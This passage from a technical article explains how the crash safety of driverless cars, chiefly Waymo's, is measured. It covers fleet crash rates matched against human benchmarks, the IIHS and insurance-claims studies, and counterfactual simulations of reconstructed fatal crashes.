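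The purpose of the trip matters too. Taxis stop at kerbs and wait for passengers far more often than private cars do, so human ride-hailing drivers would be the natural comparison. Flannagan and colleagues (2023) recorded 5.6 million miles of mostly ride-hailing driving in San Francisco and found 64.9 crashes per million miles. That is several times Scanlon and colleagues' highest estimate for the city's streets, which includes a correction for unreported crashes. Ride-hailing may be riskier, or the recordings may have included light contacts that other studies don't count. The study set no clear threshold for what counted as a crash, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

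Outsiders cannot yet do even the basic matching for most driverless fleets. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues note in *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems* that NHTSA's crash reports do not include mileage. As of December 2025, the only company they knew of that had published both its crashes and its mileage by small map area was Waymo, their employer.

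## Driverless fleets compared with matched human drivers

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's taxis had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. Waymo estimates that they were in 841 (82%) fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been over the same distance on surface streets in the same areas. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US car insurers, studied about 50 million of these miles with a different method and found 68% fewer crashes of the kind that people report to police. An accurate simulation of Waymo's system should have predicted crash rates close to those used to calculate these percentages.

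### Waymo's results by city and crash type

In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), from Waymo, analysed 56.7 million driverless miles. They took Waymo's crashes up to January 2025 from the reports that companies must file with NHTSA and sorted them into eleven types. For each type, they calculated a human crash rate matched to Waymo's vehicles, roads and locations. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%) and 91% fewer crashes in which an airbag deployed. No crash type was significantly more common for Waymo than for human drivers.

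Waymo has since repeated the calculation as its mileage has grown. For 170.7 million miles through December 2025, Waymo reported 82% fewer injury crashes, 83% fewer airbag crashes and 92% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death. The figures that Waymo (2026) gave for 220 million miles through March were 82%, 82% and 94%. The newest release, covered in September by Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes*, puts them at 82%, 82% and 95%. It gives these rates per million miles, with the human rate second in each pair:

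| Area | Waymo miles (millions) | Injury crashes, Waymo and human | Airbag crashes, Waymo and human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 and 1.95 (71% lower) | 0.30 and 1.32 (77% lower) |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 | 0.67 and 6.71 (90% lower) | 0.32 and 1.93 (84% lower) |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 and 2.49 (65% lower) | 0.28 and 1.23 (77% lower) |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 and 3.25 (84% lower) | 0.24 and 2.32 (90% lower) |
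| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 and 6.44 (87% lower) | 0.23 and 2.77 (92% lower) |
| All | 271.3 | 0.67 and 3.77 (82% lower) | 0.29 and 1.61 (82% lower) |

Crash counts can look alarming when they aren't adjusted for mileage. *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (Enrico, 2026) reported that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles had tripled as the fleet grew, although the rate per mile had fallen and most of the crashes were minor. Across all five areas, 41% of the vehicle crashes that Waymo reported to NHTSA changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph.

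Cumulative totals mix many versions of the software. Subtracting the December totals from the June totals gives a rough picture of recent driving. Over the 100.6 million miles added, Waymo had about 61 injury crashes, or 0.61 per million miles, compared with 0.71 up to December. Airbag crashes rose from 0.28 to 0.32 per million miles, a difference small enough to be chance. The newer software seems to be about as safe as the older versions, though the added miles include a new city.

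The breakdown by crash type tells a simulation developer more than the total does. These are the injury crashes through June 2026:

| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Rear-end | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
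| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Secondary (after an earlier collision) | 55 | 23 | −59% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | −82% |

Rear-end collisions make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes but only about a sixth of those expected from human drivers. In most of Waymo's rear-end collisions, the Waymo is probably the car in front. Among the two-vehicle rear-end crashes IIHS examined, another vehicle hit a Waymo in 13 and a Waymo hit another vehicle in 2. To reproduce Waymo's crash rate, a simulator must therefore also model human drivers accurately, particularly how they behave when the car ahead slows down.

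The figure for serious injuries is the most impressive and the least certain. A reduction of 95%, or 55 crashes, implies 3 crashes where human drivers would have had 58. With only 3 crashes, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 85% to 99% fewer. The count was also 3 in December, so the fleet apparently drove another 100 million miles without adding to it. This may be due to good driving, luck or late police reports. Waymo counts a crash as serious only if the police report confirms it, and marks the crash "unknown" if the report hasn't arrived by publication.

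### The IIHS study

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) uses the same federal crash reports but handles minor crashes differently. Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for crashes that nobody reported to police. The IIHS researchers instead left the human records unchanged and removed the self-driving crashes that an ordinary driver would not have reported.

The researchers began with 1,692 records from July 2021 to December 2024, covering all companies. Removing duplicates left 977 separate incidents. They then dropped incidents that happened off public roads or while a person was driving, and those that were not really crashes, such as a parking gate arm coming down on a car. They also dropped two incidents with no usable description, which left 736.

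Three researchers read the company's written account of each of these crashes and asked, "Would a reasonable person have reported this incident to police?" They assumed the car had no expensive sensors or well-known company name on it. They always answered yes if an airbag deployed, and usually answered no if a person complained of pain but then left the scene. Two of the three had to agree on each case, and all three discussed any case without that agreement. They coded 80 crashes as reportable and 79 as "maybe", and kept both groups. Of these 159 crashes, 89 involved Waymo vehicles, 64 of which had no human driver.

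Driverless vehicles had 64 crashes over about 50 million miles, a rate of 1.28 per million miles. The human rate for the same urban areas and years, excluding freeways, was 4.06 per million miles. The driverless rate was 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 75%.

That result depends on how the researchers coded the crashes. Waymo's driverless cars had 372 of the 736 crashes, or about 7.4 per million miles, and counting them all would put Waymo's crash rate 83% above the human rate. If the researchers had counted only the 25 crashes they were sure about, Waymo's rate would have been 88% below the human one. Waymo would match the human rate only if the researchers had wrongly excluded about 139 of the 308 crashes they left out, which is hard to believe even for such a subjective method.

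Teoh and colleagues checked their judgement against mentions of police in the reports. Police were involved in 68% of the crashes coded as reportable, 42% of those coded as maybe and 16% of the remaining 577. The researchers take this as a sign that their count is, if anything, too high. The percentages don't clearly support that, because the last group is so large. Its 16% is about 92 crashes, slightly more than the 88 or so with police involvement in the other two groups combined. Police may turn up at a robotaxi's minor scrape when they wouldn't for anyone else's, which is the distortion that the researchers' question was meant to remove, but the check still leaves more room for doubt than they suggest.

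### San Francisco and Austin

The IIHS results vary a good deal between cities. The rates below are again per million miles:

| Area | Police-reportable crashes, Waymo and human | Injury crashes, Waymo and human |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.10 and 4.63 (76% lower) | 0.25 and 1.33 (81% lower) |
| Los Angeles | 1.16 and 4.01 (71% lower) | 0.39 and 1.73 (77% lower) |
| San Francisco | 1.56 and 2.40 (35% lower) | 0.31 and 1.27 (76% lower) |
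| Austin | 3.60 and 3.48 (3% higher) | 0 and 1.42 |
| All | 1.28 and 4.06 (68% lower) | 0.28 and 1.49 (81% lower) |

Austin's result is very weak evidence because it comes from only two crashes in just over half a million miles. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4 to 13 crashes per million miles. IIHS's own summary, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), gives the difference as 4%. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin, with an injury crash rate 84% below the human rate.

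Streetsblog USA (2026) suggested that San Francisco's 35% might reflect inconsistent police reporting, and the injury data supports this. For injury crashes alone, San Francisco looks much like Phoenix and Los Angeles, although the Waymo rates come from only about five, seven and two crashes respectively. Injury crashes make up 53% of the human crashes in IIHS's San Francisco data, compared with 29% in Phoenix. The 2022 county data also showed that many of the area's property-damage crashes never reach the state database. The researchers counted such crashes for Waymo, so the gaps in the human data make Waymo look worse than it is.

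The boundaries of the area also matter. For San Francisco, IIHS used the Census Bureau's urbanized area, which includes suburbs far beyond the city. Its human injury crash rate is 1.27 per million miles, while Scanlon and colleagues found 3.98 on streets within the city. Missing property-damage reports can't explain that gap, since both figures cover only injury crashes. The choice of boundary made little difference in Phoenix and Los Angeles, where the two sources differ by only 7% to 12%.

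### Why Waymo's reductions are larger

The 82% and 68% reductions differ mostly because Waymo's figure covers injury crashes, while the IIHS figure includes crashes in which nobody was hurt. For injury crashes, IIHS found a reduction of 81%, almost the same as Waymo's. The agreement is partly a coincidence, because the underlying rates are far apart. The IIHS study found rates of 0.28 for driverless cars and 1.49 for human drivers, while Waymo's found 0.67 and 3.77.

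Waymo's own injury crash rate is higher in its data than in the IIHS study because Waymo counts every crash in which anyone alleged an injury. The IIHS researchers judged that 31 of the 56 crashes with minor injuries in their full sample were too slight to report. The human injury rate in San Francisco also depends on how it is calculated. It is 1.27 for the urbanized area, 3.98 for the city's streets, and 5.82 after the correction for unreported crashes. Waymo's current figure for human drivers, which is also weighted by where its taxis drive, is 6.71. The years and boundaries are not identical, but the human rate increases fivefold across these figures with no change in how anybody drives. Most of these adjustments are defensible, and Waymo's weighting by location gives a closer match than IIHS attempted. The IIHS study is still a useful check because it finds a large difference between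 Waymo and human drivers without these adjustments.

How IIHS combined its cities matters little. Its overall human rate gives most weight to the places where people drive most, whereas Waymo drove more than half of its miles in Phoenix. Weighting the four human rates by Waymo's mileage gives 3.84 per million miles instead of 4.06, and Waymo's rate is 67% lower than that.

The IIHS comparison does not fully match vehicles or roads. It includes human-driven trucks and motorcycles, though passenger vehicles account for over 90% of urban mileage. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human crashes, and nobody has the mileage data needed to calculate how this affects the crash rates.

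### Insurance claims

Insurance claims do not depend on police reporting. *Comparative safety performance of autonomous- and human drivers* (Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues, 2024), a study led by the reinsurer Swiss Re with Waymo co-authors, compared claims against Waymo with claims against human drivers. Over 3.8 million miles, Waymo had 76% fewer property-damage claims and no bodily-injury claims. A follow-up over 25 million miles found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims, so the earlier absence of injury claims was partly due to the shorter distance.

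The follow-up also compared Waymo's cars with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, to address the objection that Waymo's cars are simply newer than most. Waymo had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims. These percentages imply that the newer human-driven cars had roughly 14% fewer property damage claims and 20% fewer injury claims than the average car, which accounts for only a small part of Waymo's advantage.

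Insurance claims depend partly on who was at fault in a crash. If another driver runs into the back of a Waymo, the claim normally goes to that driver's insurer, so the claims studies leave out many of the rear-end crashes that dominate Waymo's record. This probably helps explain why their reductions are larger than the 68% that IIHS found. A developer checking a simulator against claims data would also have to determine who was at fault in each simulated crash.

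### The RAVE checklist

Researchers have tried to standardize these choices in the RAVE (Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation) checklist, a set of recommendations for studies that compare self-driving and human crash rates. It is now on its way to becoming an international standard.

One of its main recommendations is to reconcile the different rules under which companies and ordinary drivers report crashes. Waymo and IIHS both did this, but in opposite ways. Another is to align the two sets of data as closely as the available records allow, which is why Waymo weighted human crash rates by location.

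A third recommendation is to report results as crashes per mile rather than miles between crashes, which is how Tesla presents its own. In the checklist's example, one system drives 1 million miles per crash against a human figure of 750,000, and another drives 500,000 against 250,000. Both go 250,000 miles further per crash than human drivers, but the first has 25% fewer crashes per mile and the second has 50% fewer.

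### Objections to the fleet comparisons

Waymo employees wrote most of this research. Waymo responds that the papers were peer-reviewed and that anyone can download the crash list, the mileage and the human rates and repeat the calculations. The IIHS study is the best outside check so far, but it isn't fully independent, since it relied on mileage that Waymo reports voluntarily and on crash descriptions that the companies wrote and often redacted. Waymo also lists IIHS's chief research officer among its "safety research partners". Small errors in the mileage would have little effect on the results. If Waymo had overstated its miles by 10%, the reduction in injury crashes would be 80% instead of 82%. The advantage would disappear only if the true mileage were less than a fifth of what Waymo reports.

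Critics also object that the human crash rate includes people who drive drunk, distracted or aggressively. Teoh and colleagues agree that having a lower rate does not make a fleet "safe", but they regard the way people actually drive as a legitimate standard. Waymo says the comparison measures the effect of its taxis on the status quo, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive drivers travel. Goodall estimates that careful drivers crash at about two-thirds of the general rate. A rough adjustment of the IIHS figures by that ratio lowers the human rate from 4.06 to 2.71, and Waymo's rate is still 53% below the adjusted rate.

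Empty cars also complicate the comparison, because an empty taxi has nobody inside to hurt. Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California now carry no passenger. In the IIHS data, 81% of reportable crashes with an empty Waymo caused only property damage, compared with 55% when someone was on board. Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone in the crash and that its airbags deploy whether or not the car is occupied. Crashes with airbag deployment are down 82%, the same as injury crashes, so empty seats can't explain most of the difference. A simulation that puts a passenger in every car would still predict too many injuries.

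No crash rate is available for other companies because NHTSA's reporting order requires crash reports for everything from Level 2 driver assistance upwards, but not mileage. *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)* (Espeland, 2026) outlines the order for the agency. IIHS found 41 reportable driverless crashes by Cruise, which stopped driverless operation in October 2023, but could not say whether that record was good or terrible. Teoh and colleagues want NHTSA to require mileage by month and location, with driverless and supervised miles listed separately.

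An amendment to the order that took effect in June 2025 also raised the threshold for property damage, bringing it closer to the police threshold, so a fall in total reports since then is not evidence of better driving. Injury and airbag crashes remain reportable, so comparisons based on them should be largely unaffected. According to the IIHS researchers, the fleets have grown so much that reading every account by hand is no longer practical.

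Finally, the crash rates in the tables above don't count dangerous or disruptive driving that doesn't end in a collision. In Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026), Ahmed Banafa of San José State University gives the example of robotaxis causing gridlock in San Francisco. Federal investigators are also looking into reports that Waymo's cars passed stopped school buses in Austin.

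### Using the fleet record to check a simulator

Developers can use the fleet's crash record to check a simulator. A simulation of Waymo's software on the same mix of streets should produce about 0.29 airbag crashes per million miles. The 95% confidence interval, based on 80 crashes, is 0.23 to 0.37, narrow enough to detect a simulator that is wrong by a factor of two. For serious injuries, the interval is about 0.002 to 0.032 per million miles, so two simulators could differ tenfold in their serious-injury rates and both be consistent with Waymo's record so far.

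There is no usable target for deaths yet. At the 2022 county rates, about seven human-driven vehicles would have been in fatal crashes over the miles Waymo drove in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles. Even if an ADS had only a quarter of the human rate, a reliable test would need enough miles for about ten human-driven vehicles to be in fatal crashes. For this reason, Waymo includes fatal crashes with serious injuries instead of reporting them separately.

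The target also does not carry over to new places. Waymo's taxis use only roads that the company has mapped, as Quartz (2026) notes, and the published comparison still leaves out freeways. Applying San Francisco's 90% reduction in injury crashes to the human rate in Los Angeles would have predicted 0.25 injury crashes per million miles for Waymo there, but the actual rate is 0.86. Waymo's rate varies much less between cities than the human rate does, so the percentage reduction depends heavily on the local human rate.

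A simulator could match the target by accident if too many intersection crashes offset too few rear-end ones. Comparing each crash type separately makes this less likely, and the 88 rear-end injury crashes are enough for a reasonable test. But the fleet totals don't show how the cars moved before each crash, or what a different driver would have done in the same few seconds.

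## Real crashes replayed with a different driver

Counterfactual simulation re-runs a reconstructed crash with the ADS in place of one of the human drivers to estimate what it would have done. The method is most useful for fatal crashes, which are still too rare in Waymo's fleet to give a meaningful rate.

### Reconstructing a crash and replacing the driver

In *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes within an Autonomous Vehicle* (2021), Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues applied the method to fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, where Waymo's taxis operate. Waymo hired an engineering firm to work out how everyone moved before each impact, using police reports, photographs, witness statements and, for some crashes, the cars' data recorders. The firm did not know that Waymo was its client or what the reconstructions were for, so it had no reason to make the crashes easier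 to avoid.

Waymo loaded each reconstruction into a 3D map that its cars had recorded at the crash site. The researchers couldn't just start the ADS where the human driver had been a few seconds before impact. Suppose the human was doing 65 mph in a 45 mph zone and was 145 metres from the collision point five seconds before impact. An ADS that starts from the same spot and keeps to the limit needs 7.2 seconds to get there, by which time the other car has crossed. The ADS avoids the crash only because it arrived later, and on another day it could arrive just as another car is crossing.

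The researchers therefore timed each run so that the ADS and the other car would reach the point where their paths crossed at the same moment if neither driver reacted. Each run began far enough back that the ADS was driving normally and its sensors could not yet detect the other car. If the human had run a red light, the researchers gave the ADS an artificial green light while they worked out the timing, then restored the red light for the actual run.

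In these runs the other driver never brakes or swerves, even if the real one did. Scanlon and colleagues consider this conservative, because drivers often try to avoid a crash at the last moment. Some of their other choices also made the test harder. They ran every simulation five times and kept the worst result, although the repeats barely differed. Where they did not know when a light had turned amber, they tried timings half a second apart and kept the worst collision. But the reconstructions mostly left out uninvolved traffic, which probably made the test easier, because a queue of cars on a real road can hide a turning vehicle or block an escape route.

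When a simulated collision still happened, the researchers estimated the risk of a serious injury. They used the speeds and angle of impact to calculate the direction of the force and each vehicle's delta-v, its change in velocity during the collision. Statistical models based on past crashes converted these into a probability. The direction matters because a side impact is more dangerous than a frontal one with the same delta-v. For pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, the researchers based the estimate on impact speed and orientation. They did not try to predict deaths, which also depend on things like the victim's health before the crash.

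### Fatal crashes in Chandler, 2008 to 2017

Chandler had 107 fatal crashes in those ten years. Waymo could not obtain suitable records for 15 of them, and the road had changed too much at the site of one more. The first collisions in the other 91 crashes involved 166 road users. The researchers did not replace the 29 motorcyclists, 17 pedestrians, 4 cyclists, 4 heavy vehicles or 2 vehicles with trailers, because Waymo's ADS drives ordinary passenger vehicles. They also left out 19 vehicles that fell outside the ODD, for example because the speed limit was above 45 mph or the route went through an unmapped driveway. This left 91 vehicles, in 72 of the 91 crashes.

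The researchers called a driver the initiator if they made the first unexpected move, such as turning left across oncoming traffic, and the responder if they had to react to it. These labels do not assign legal blame. Replacing one driver at a time gave 52 simulations in the initiating role and 39 in the responding role:

| Type of crash | ADS as initiator | ADS as responder |
|---|---|---|
| Intersection | 36, all avoided | 21: 17 avoided, 4 less severe |
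| Pedestrian | 6, all avoided | 10, all avoided |
| Single vehicle | 6, all avoided | None |
| Rear-end | 2, both avoided | 3, all unchanged |
| Cyclist | 1, avoided | 3, all avoided |
| Head-on | 1, avoided | 2, both avoided |
| Total | 52 avoided | 32 avoided, 4 less severe, 3 unchanged |

The perfect score in the initiating role is less impressive than it sounds, because the original drivers had run red lights, drifted out of their lanes or turned without a large enough gap. An ADS that stops at red lights and stays in its lane avoids such crashes almost by definition, and the simulated one never needed an emergency manoeuvre to do so. The runs confirm that the software behaved properly at 52 places where a person had not, but they could not reveal a rare fault, such as one that makes it run one red light in a million.

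The responding role is a harder test because someone else creates the danger. The ADS avoided 32 of these crashes (82%). In 20 of them, it slowed or moved aside early enough that it needed neither hard braking (more than half the acceleration of gravity) nor a sharp swerve. In four others, the ADS still collided, but less severely. Each time, another driver turned left in front of it at the last moment, and its impact speed was 19% to 66% lower than the human driver's. The estimated risk of serious injury fell only from 48% to 37% in one of these cases, but from 11% to 0.7% in another. In the three unchanged crashes, another vehicle hit the ADS from behind, and the ADS had driven much as the human had.

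The 82% is imprecise because it comes from only 39 cases. If those were a random sample of such crashes, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 67% to 91%. Scanlon and colleagues also note that the ADS avoided some intersection crashes by small margins, and they simulated only one version of each reconstruction. Some of those results could have changed if the police evidence had put the other car a few metres further on. The percentages are not estimates of how many deaths the taxis would prevent, because they don't account for how often an ADS would get into each situation.

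The researchers used local crashes because the mix of crashes differs from place to place. Crossing and turning crashes make up a larger share of fatal crashes in Chandler than in the rest of the Phoenix area, and the Phoenix area has a smaller share of single-vehicle crashes than the rest of the country. Analysts would have to reweight a national sample to fit the ODD. But the local sample is small. If Waymo judged its software on these 72 crashes alone, it might end up with a system that handles them well but is no better in other situations.

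### The comparison with an attentive driver

Many of the drivers in the Chandler crashes were impaired, according to police, and others may have been drowsy or distracted, so doing better than they did is a low standard. In a follow-up, *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues compared the ADS with NIEON, a computer model of a driver who is "non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict". Nobody drives like this all the time, so the model is a higher standard than the average person.

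NIEON's response time depends on how the danger develops. For example, a driver approaching an intersection expects an oncoming car to wait before turning. As that car moves forward, evidence against this expectation builds up, and the modeled driver responds once there has been enough time to notice the change. The modeled driver then brakes at up to 8.3 m/s², reaching that level in just under 0.3 seconds, and can also swerve. Waymo based the response times on recordings of real driving.

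The researchers set aside the 3 rear-end crashes and the 20 crashes that the ADS had avoided without an emergency manoeuvre. That left 16 conflicts. The ADS avoided a collision in 12 of them and NIEON in 10. To include the collisions that still happened but were milder, the researchers added up the risk of serious injury across the cases:

risk reduction = 1 − (total risk in the simulated outcomes ÷ total risk in the original crashes)

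If two crashes originally carried serious-injury risks of 40% and 10%, a driver who avoids the first and leaves the second unchanged prevents half the crashes but removes 80% of the total risk (1 − 10/50). By this measure, the ADS reduced serious-injury risk by 93% and NIEON reduced it by 84%, so NIEON left more than twice as much of the original risk (16% versus 7%).

A difference of two collisions in 16 is too small to show that the ADS avoids more crashes than an attentive person. The injury results are more consistent. In all six conflicts where the ADS, NIEON or both crashed, the injury risk was lower with the ADS, mainly because it reacted sooner. All six involved another driver turning left, and in three, NIEON had not begun to brake or swerve before impact.

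The comparison covers only the last moments before a crash. NIEON takes over from the ADS once a conflict has begun, so it starts with the ADS's speed and position. This helps the model where the ADS had already slowed down, but it hurt in one case where the ADS was travelling at the speed limit and the original driver had been just below it. NIEON had no time to brake and hit the turning vehicle slightly harder than the human had. A careful person might have avoided some of the 16 conflicts altogether, which this experiment could not detect.

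Human models also need to be checked against human drivers. In the Chalmers University of Technology thesis *Towards More Reliable Pre-Crash Virtual Safety Assessment*, Olleja (2024) tested two other models, which a UN regulation offers as examples of a "competent and careful" driver. Olleja replayed 38 real near-crashes, in which another car had cut in, with each model in place of the real driver. One model braked half a second later than the real drivers on average and crashed in three cases where they had avoided a collision. The other braked 0.7 seconds earlier than they did. The sample somewhat favours the humans, because a near-crash is by definition a case where the driver avoided a crash. An ADS could still outperform the slower model and be worse than the people it replaces. Olleja did not test NIEON.

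Waymo uses NIEON much more widely in its Collision Avoidance Testing programme, which it has been developing since 2016. The scenarios come from police databases, dashcam recordings, Waymo's own driving and experts' knowledge of the places where its cars will operate. Most often, staff stage a situation on a closed track, record it and reproduce it in simulation. They can then change the speeds or positions of the other road users until the ADS is likely to need an emergency manoeuvre. After its cars met crowds in San Francisco, for example, Waymo staged a pedestrian breaking away from a group into the car's path. If a situation is too dangerous to stage, such as one at high speed, engineers create it entirely on a computer.

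Each new software release goes through thousands of these scenarios within hours. Waymo reports that its ADS consistently matches or outperforms NIEON, both for collisions in general and for those that could cause serious injury. This result is not a crash rate, and it is weaker evidence than an outside test would be because Waymo chooses the scenarios and built the human model.

### Crashes that safety drivers may have prevented

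Before Waymo runs cars without a driver, trained safety drivers supervise the automated driving system and take over when they see danger. This protects the public but makes the software look safer in the crash record than it is. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall et al., 2020) uses simulation to estimate what would have happened if the safety drivers had not taken over.

The data cover 6.1 million miles around Phoenix in 2019, plus one collision from a much smaller amount of driverless travel. For each takeover, the researchers gave the software the recorded sensor data and the car's position and speed just before the human stepped in. They used the version that was in the car that day, because these same events had helped improve later versions. The simulator then continued the drive for a few seconds with the software in control, and the researchers checked whether the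 car would have hit another road user. The simulations showed no contact for more than 99.9% of takeovers.

Waymo counted 47 contacts, 18 of them real and 29 simulated. Of the 16 rear-end contacts, 14 were real, probably because a safety driver can do little about a car approaching from behind. Of the 15 contacts at an angle, which are typical of intersections, 14 were simulated. Without the simulated cases, the ADS would have appeared to have almost no intersection crashes.

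The simulated contacts also greatly affect the overall rate. Eight of the 47 contacts were serious enough for an airbag to open in one of the vehicles, three in reality and five in simulation. The rate of these crashes is about 1.3 per million miles with the simulated ones and 0.5 without them. The human rate for streets in the same county in 2022 was 1.32. The 2019 software was therefore about as safe as human drivers if the simulated crashes count and more than twice as safe if they don't, though eight events are too few for either figure to be precise. Waymo's driverless cars in Phoenix have since recorded a rate of 0.30. Better software could account for the improvement, but the 2019 simulations may also have produced too many serious crashes.

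### What other people would have done

The results of a counterfactual simulation depend on how other road users behave, but the recording doesn't show how they would have reacted to a different driver. Schwall and colleagues give the example of an ADS that begins to slow for a pedestrian near a crosswalk. The safety driver sees that the pedestrian isn't going to cross, takes over and speeds up again, so the car behind never needs to brake. If the simulated ADS keeps slowing while the car behind repeats its recorded movements, the two can collide in the simulation, which is the usual kind of false alarm with replayed traffic.

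In such cases Waymo replaced the other person's recorded movements with a model of how people brake or swerve in an emergency. The model gave one response to each situation, whereas real people vary. Suppose two cars are driving at 20 m/s (45 mph), 20 metres apart, when the one in front brakes to a stop at 6 m/s². A following driver who brakes equally hard stops in time if they react within one second. If they take 1.5 seconds, they hit the car in front at a relative speed of 9 m/s (20 mph). If the cars weigh the same, each has a delta-v of about 10 mph, the level at which Waymo expected a front airbag to open. Changing the assumed reaction time by half a second can therefore change the result from no contact to one of the most serious crashes in the dataset.

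Simulating a single "typical" reaction can give the wrong number of crashes even if that reaction is right on average. If 80% of drivers would stop in time and the modeled driver always does, the simulation shows no crashes when one in five drivers should crash. Schwall and colleagues acknowledge that models with a range of responses could capture this variation, but they chose a single response for transparency and simplicity.

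Sometimes the researchers assumed that the other driver would not react. One safety driver took over late at night when a car approached on the wrong side of the road. In the simulation, the ADS stopped completely and the other car hit it at 29 mph. Waymo assumed from the circumstances that the other driver was badly impaired or exhausted and would have carried on. That assumption is plausible, but with a different one the event would not have been among the eight serious crashes.

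### The choice of crashes to replay

Detailed crash reconstructions are expensive, and many countries have none. Developers can instead take near-crashes or ordinary driving, remove the driver's successful reaction and let the simulator produce a crash. *Can non-crash naturalistic driving data be an alternative to crash data* (Olleja, Bärgman and Lübbe, 2022) checks whether crashes made this way resemble real ones.

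The researchers started with 134 reconstructed rear-end crashes on German motorways. They generated another 131 from near-crashes recorded in instrumented American cars, and 378 from drone footage of ordinary traffic on German motorways. To generate a crash, they waited until the car in front began to brake and then kept the following car at a constant speed, as if its driver were asleep. Finally, they equipped the following car with automatic emergency braking and ran every crash again. They tried a basic system and one that waits until the driver can no longer steer around the obstacle comfortably:

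| Source of the crashes | Crashes | Left with basic system | Left with later-braking system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstructed real crashes | 134 | 22 (16%) | 34 (25%) |
| Generated from near-crashes | 131 | 12 (9%) | 19.9 (15%) |
| Generated from ordinary driving | 378 | 11 (3%) | 41 (11%) |

(One figure is not a whole number because the near-crash data lacked the cars' positions within the lane, so the researchers averaged over several possibilities.)

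The same basic system fails to prevent 16% of real crashes but only 3% of those generated from ordinary driving, because the generated crashes are too mild. In more than half of the real crashes, the car in front was standing still or moving slowly rather than braking, perhaps at the end of a traffic jam, and the following car approached it fast. Ordinary traffic contains few such situations because most cars follow one another at similar speeds. When the events began, the speed difference between the two cars was at most 10 km/h in 13% of the real crashes, 75% of those generated from near-crashes and 89% of those generated from ordinary driving.

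Some of the mismatch comes from comparing different kinds of driving. The American near-crashes happened on all types of road, mostly at lower speeds, and the German database includes only crashes in which someone was thought to be hurt. But the drone footage came from the same country and type of road as the real crashes, and its results matched them least. Matching the road and the place is not enough if the sample leaves out the situations that cause the worst crashes.

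Olleja and colleagues considered the share of crashes avoided similar for near-crashes and real crashes, and thought near-crashes might be useful for comparing systems. Near-crashes are less suitable for estimating how many crashes will remain, since 9% is little more than half of 16%. In a later thesis, *Driving Behavior and Safety Targets*, Olleja (2026) concludes more strongly that artificial crashes can lead to inaccurate estimates of a system's benefits.

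A more realistic model of the following driver does not solve this problem. Olleja's 2024 thesis describes a rear-end crash model that includes drivers who fall asleep, look away from the road for various lengths of time or brake less hard than they could. Its developers checked the crashes it produced against reconstructed real ones. Most inattentive drivers eventually look up, so the average delta-v was about half what it would be if every driver were asleep. Using such a model with the near-crash data would make the generated crashes even milder. Checking the model against real crashes is difficult because a database of injury crashes contains few of the minor collisions that a realistic model should also produce.

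### Crashes that only an ADS would cause

Replaying human crashes can show whether an ADS repeats human mistakes and how well it handles other people's, but it cannot reveal crashes that happen only because an ADS is driving. Human crash reports don't include failures such as a laser scanner detecting spray as a wall, or a software fault stopping a car in the middle of an intersection. People may also misread what an ADS is about to do, or drive differently around it, and cause crashes that would not have happened with a human driver. Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge both problems and say that their method is not enough by itself to show that an ADS is ready for the road.

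The Chandler runs tested the ADS with its sensors performing normally. The simulator reproduced the sensors' range, blind spots and delays, but the researchers did not examine how the results would change if the sensors performed unusually badly. In the follow-up, Scanlon and colleagues made the test stricter by giving every part of the software a delay as long as those in its slowest 5% of cases. They still left out failures of individual components and extreme delays that might occur very rarely.

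A few crashes in Waymo's takeover data seem to depend on how the ADS drives. In four of the simulated contacts, the ADS was slowing for a right turn with its signal on when another car tried to pass it on the right. In another, it braked almost to a stop in the middle of a left turn, and the car behind hit it at a relative speed of 16 mph. The other drivers were at least partly responsible, but a human might have avoided these contacts by turning more quickly. The contacts fit the later fleet record, in which rear-end collisions make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. That pattern would have been hard to predict from the fatal crashes in Chandler, where only 3 of the 39 responding cases were rear-end collisions.

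Developers therefore look for such crashes in other ways. Engineers use hazard analysis to consider how each part of the system could fail and what would follow, without waiting for an example. Waymo also builds in ways to detect hardware faults, reruns old driving logs with new software and adds any new kind of conflict to its test scenarios. It introduces its system gradually, with safety drivers at first, so unexpected behaviour is less likely to hurt anyone.

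The broadest search is a virtual deployment, in which the ADS drives billions of simulated miles through everyday traffic. Because the engineers don't choose each conflict in advance, the simulation can produce conflicts that nobody anticipated. But the ADS will have rear-end crashes at a realistic rate only if the simulated drivers behind it follow as closely and look away as often as real drivers do.

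## Simulated traffic compared with recorded traffic and crash statistics

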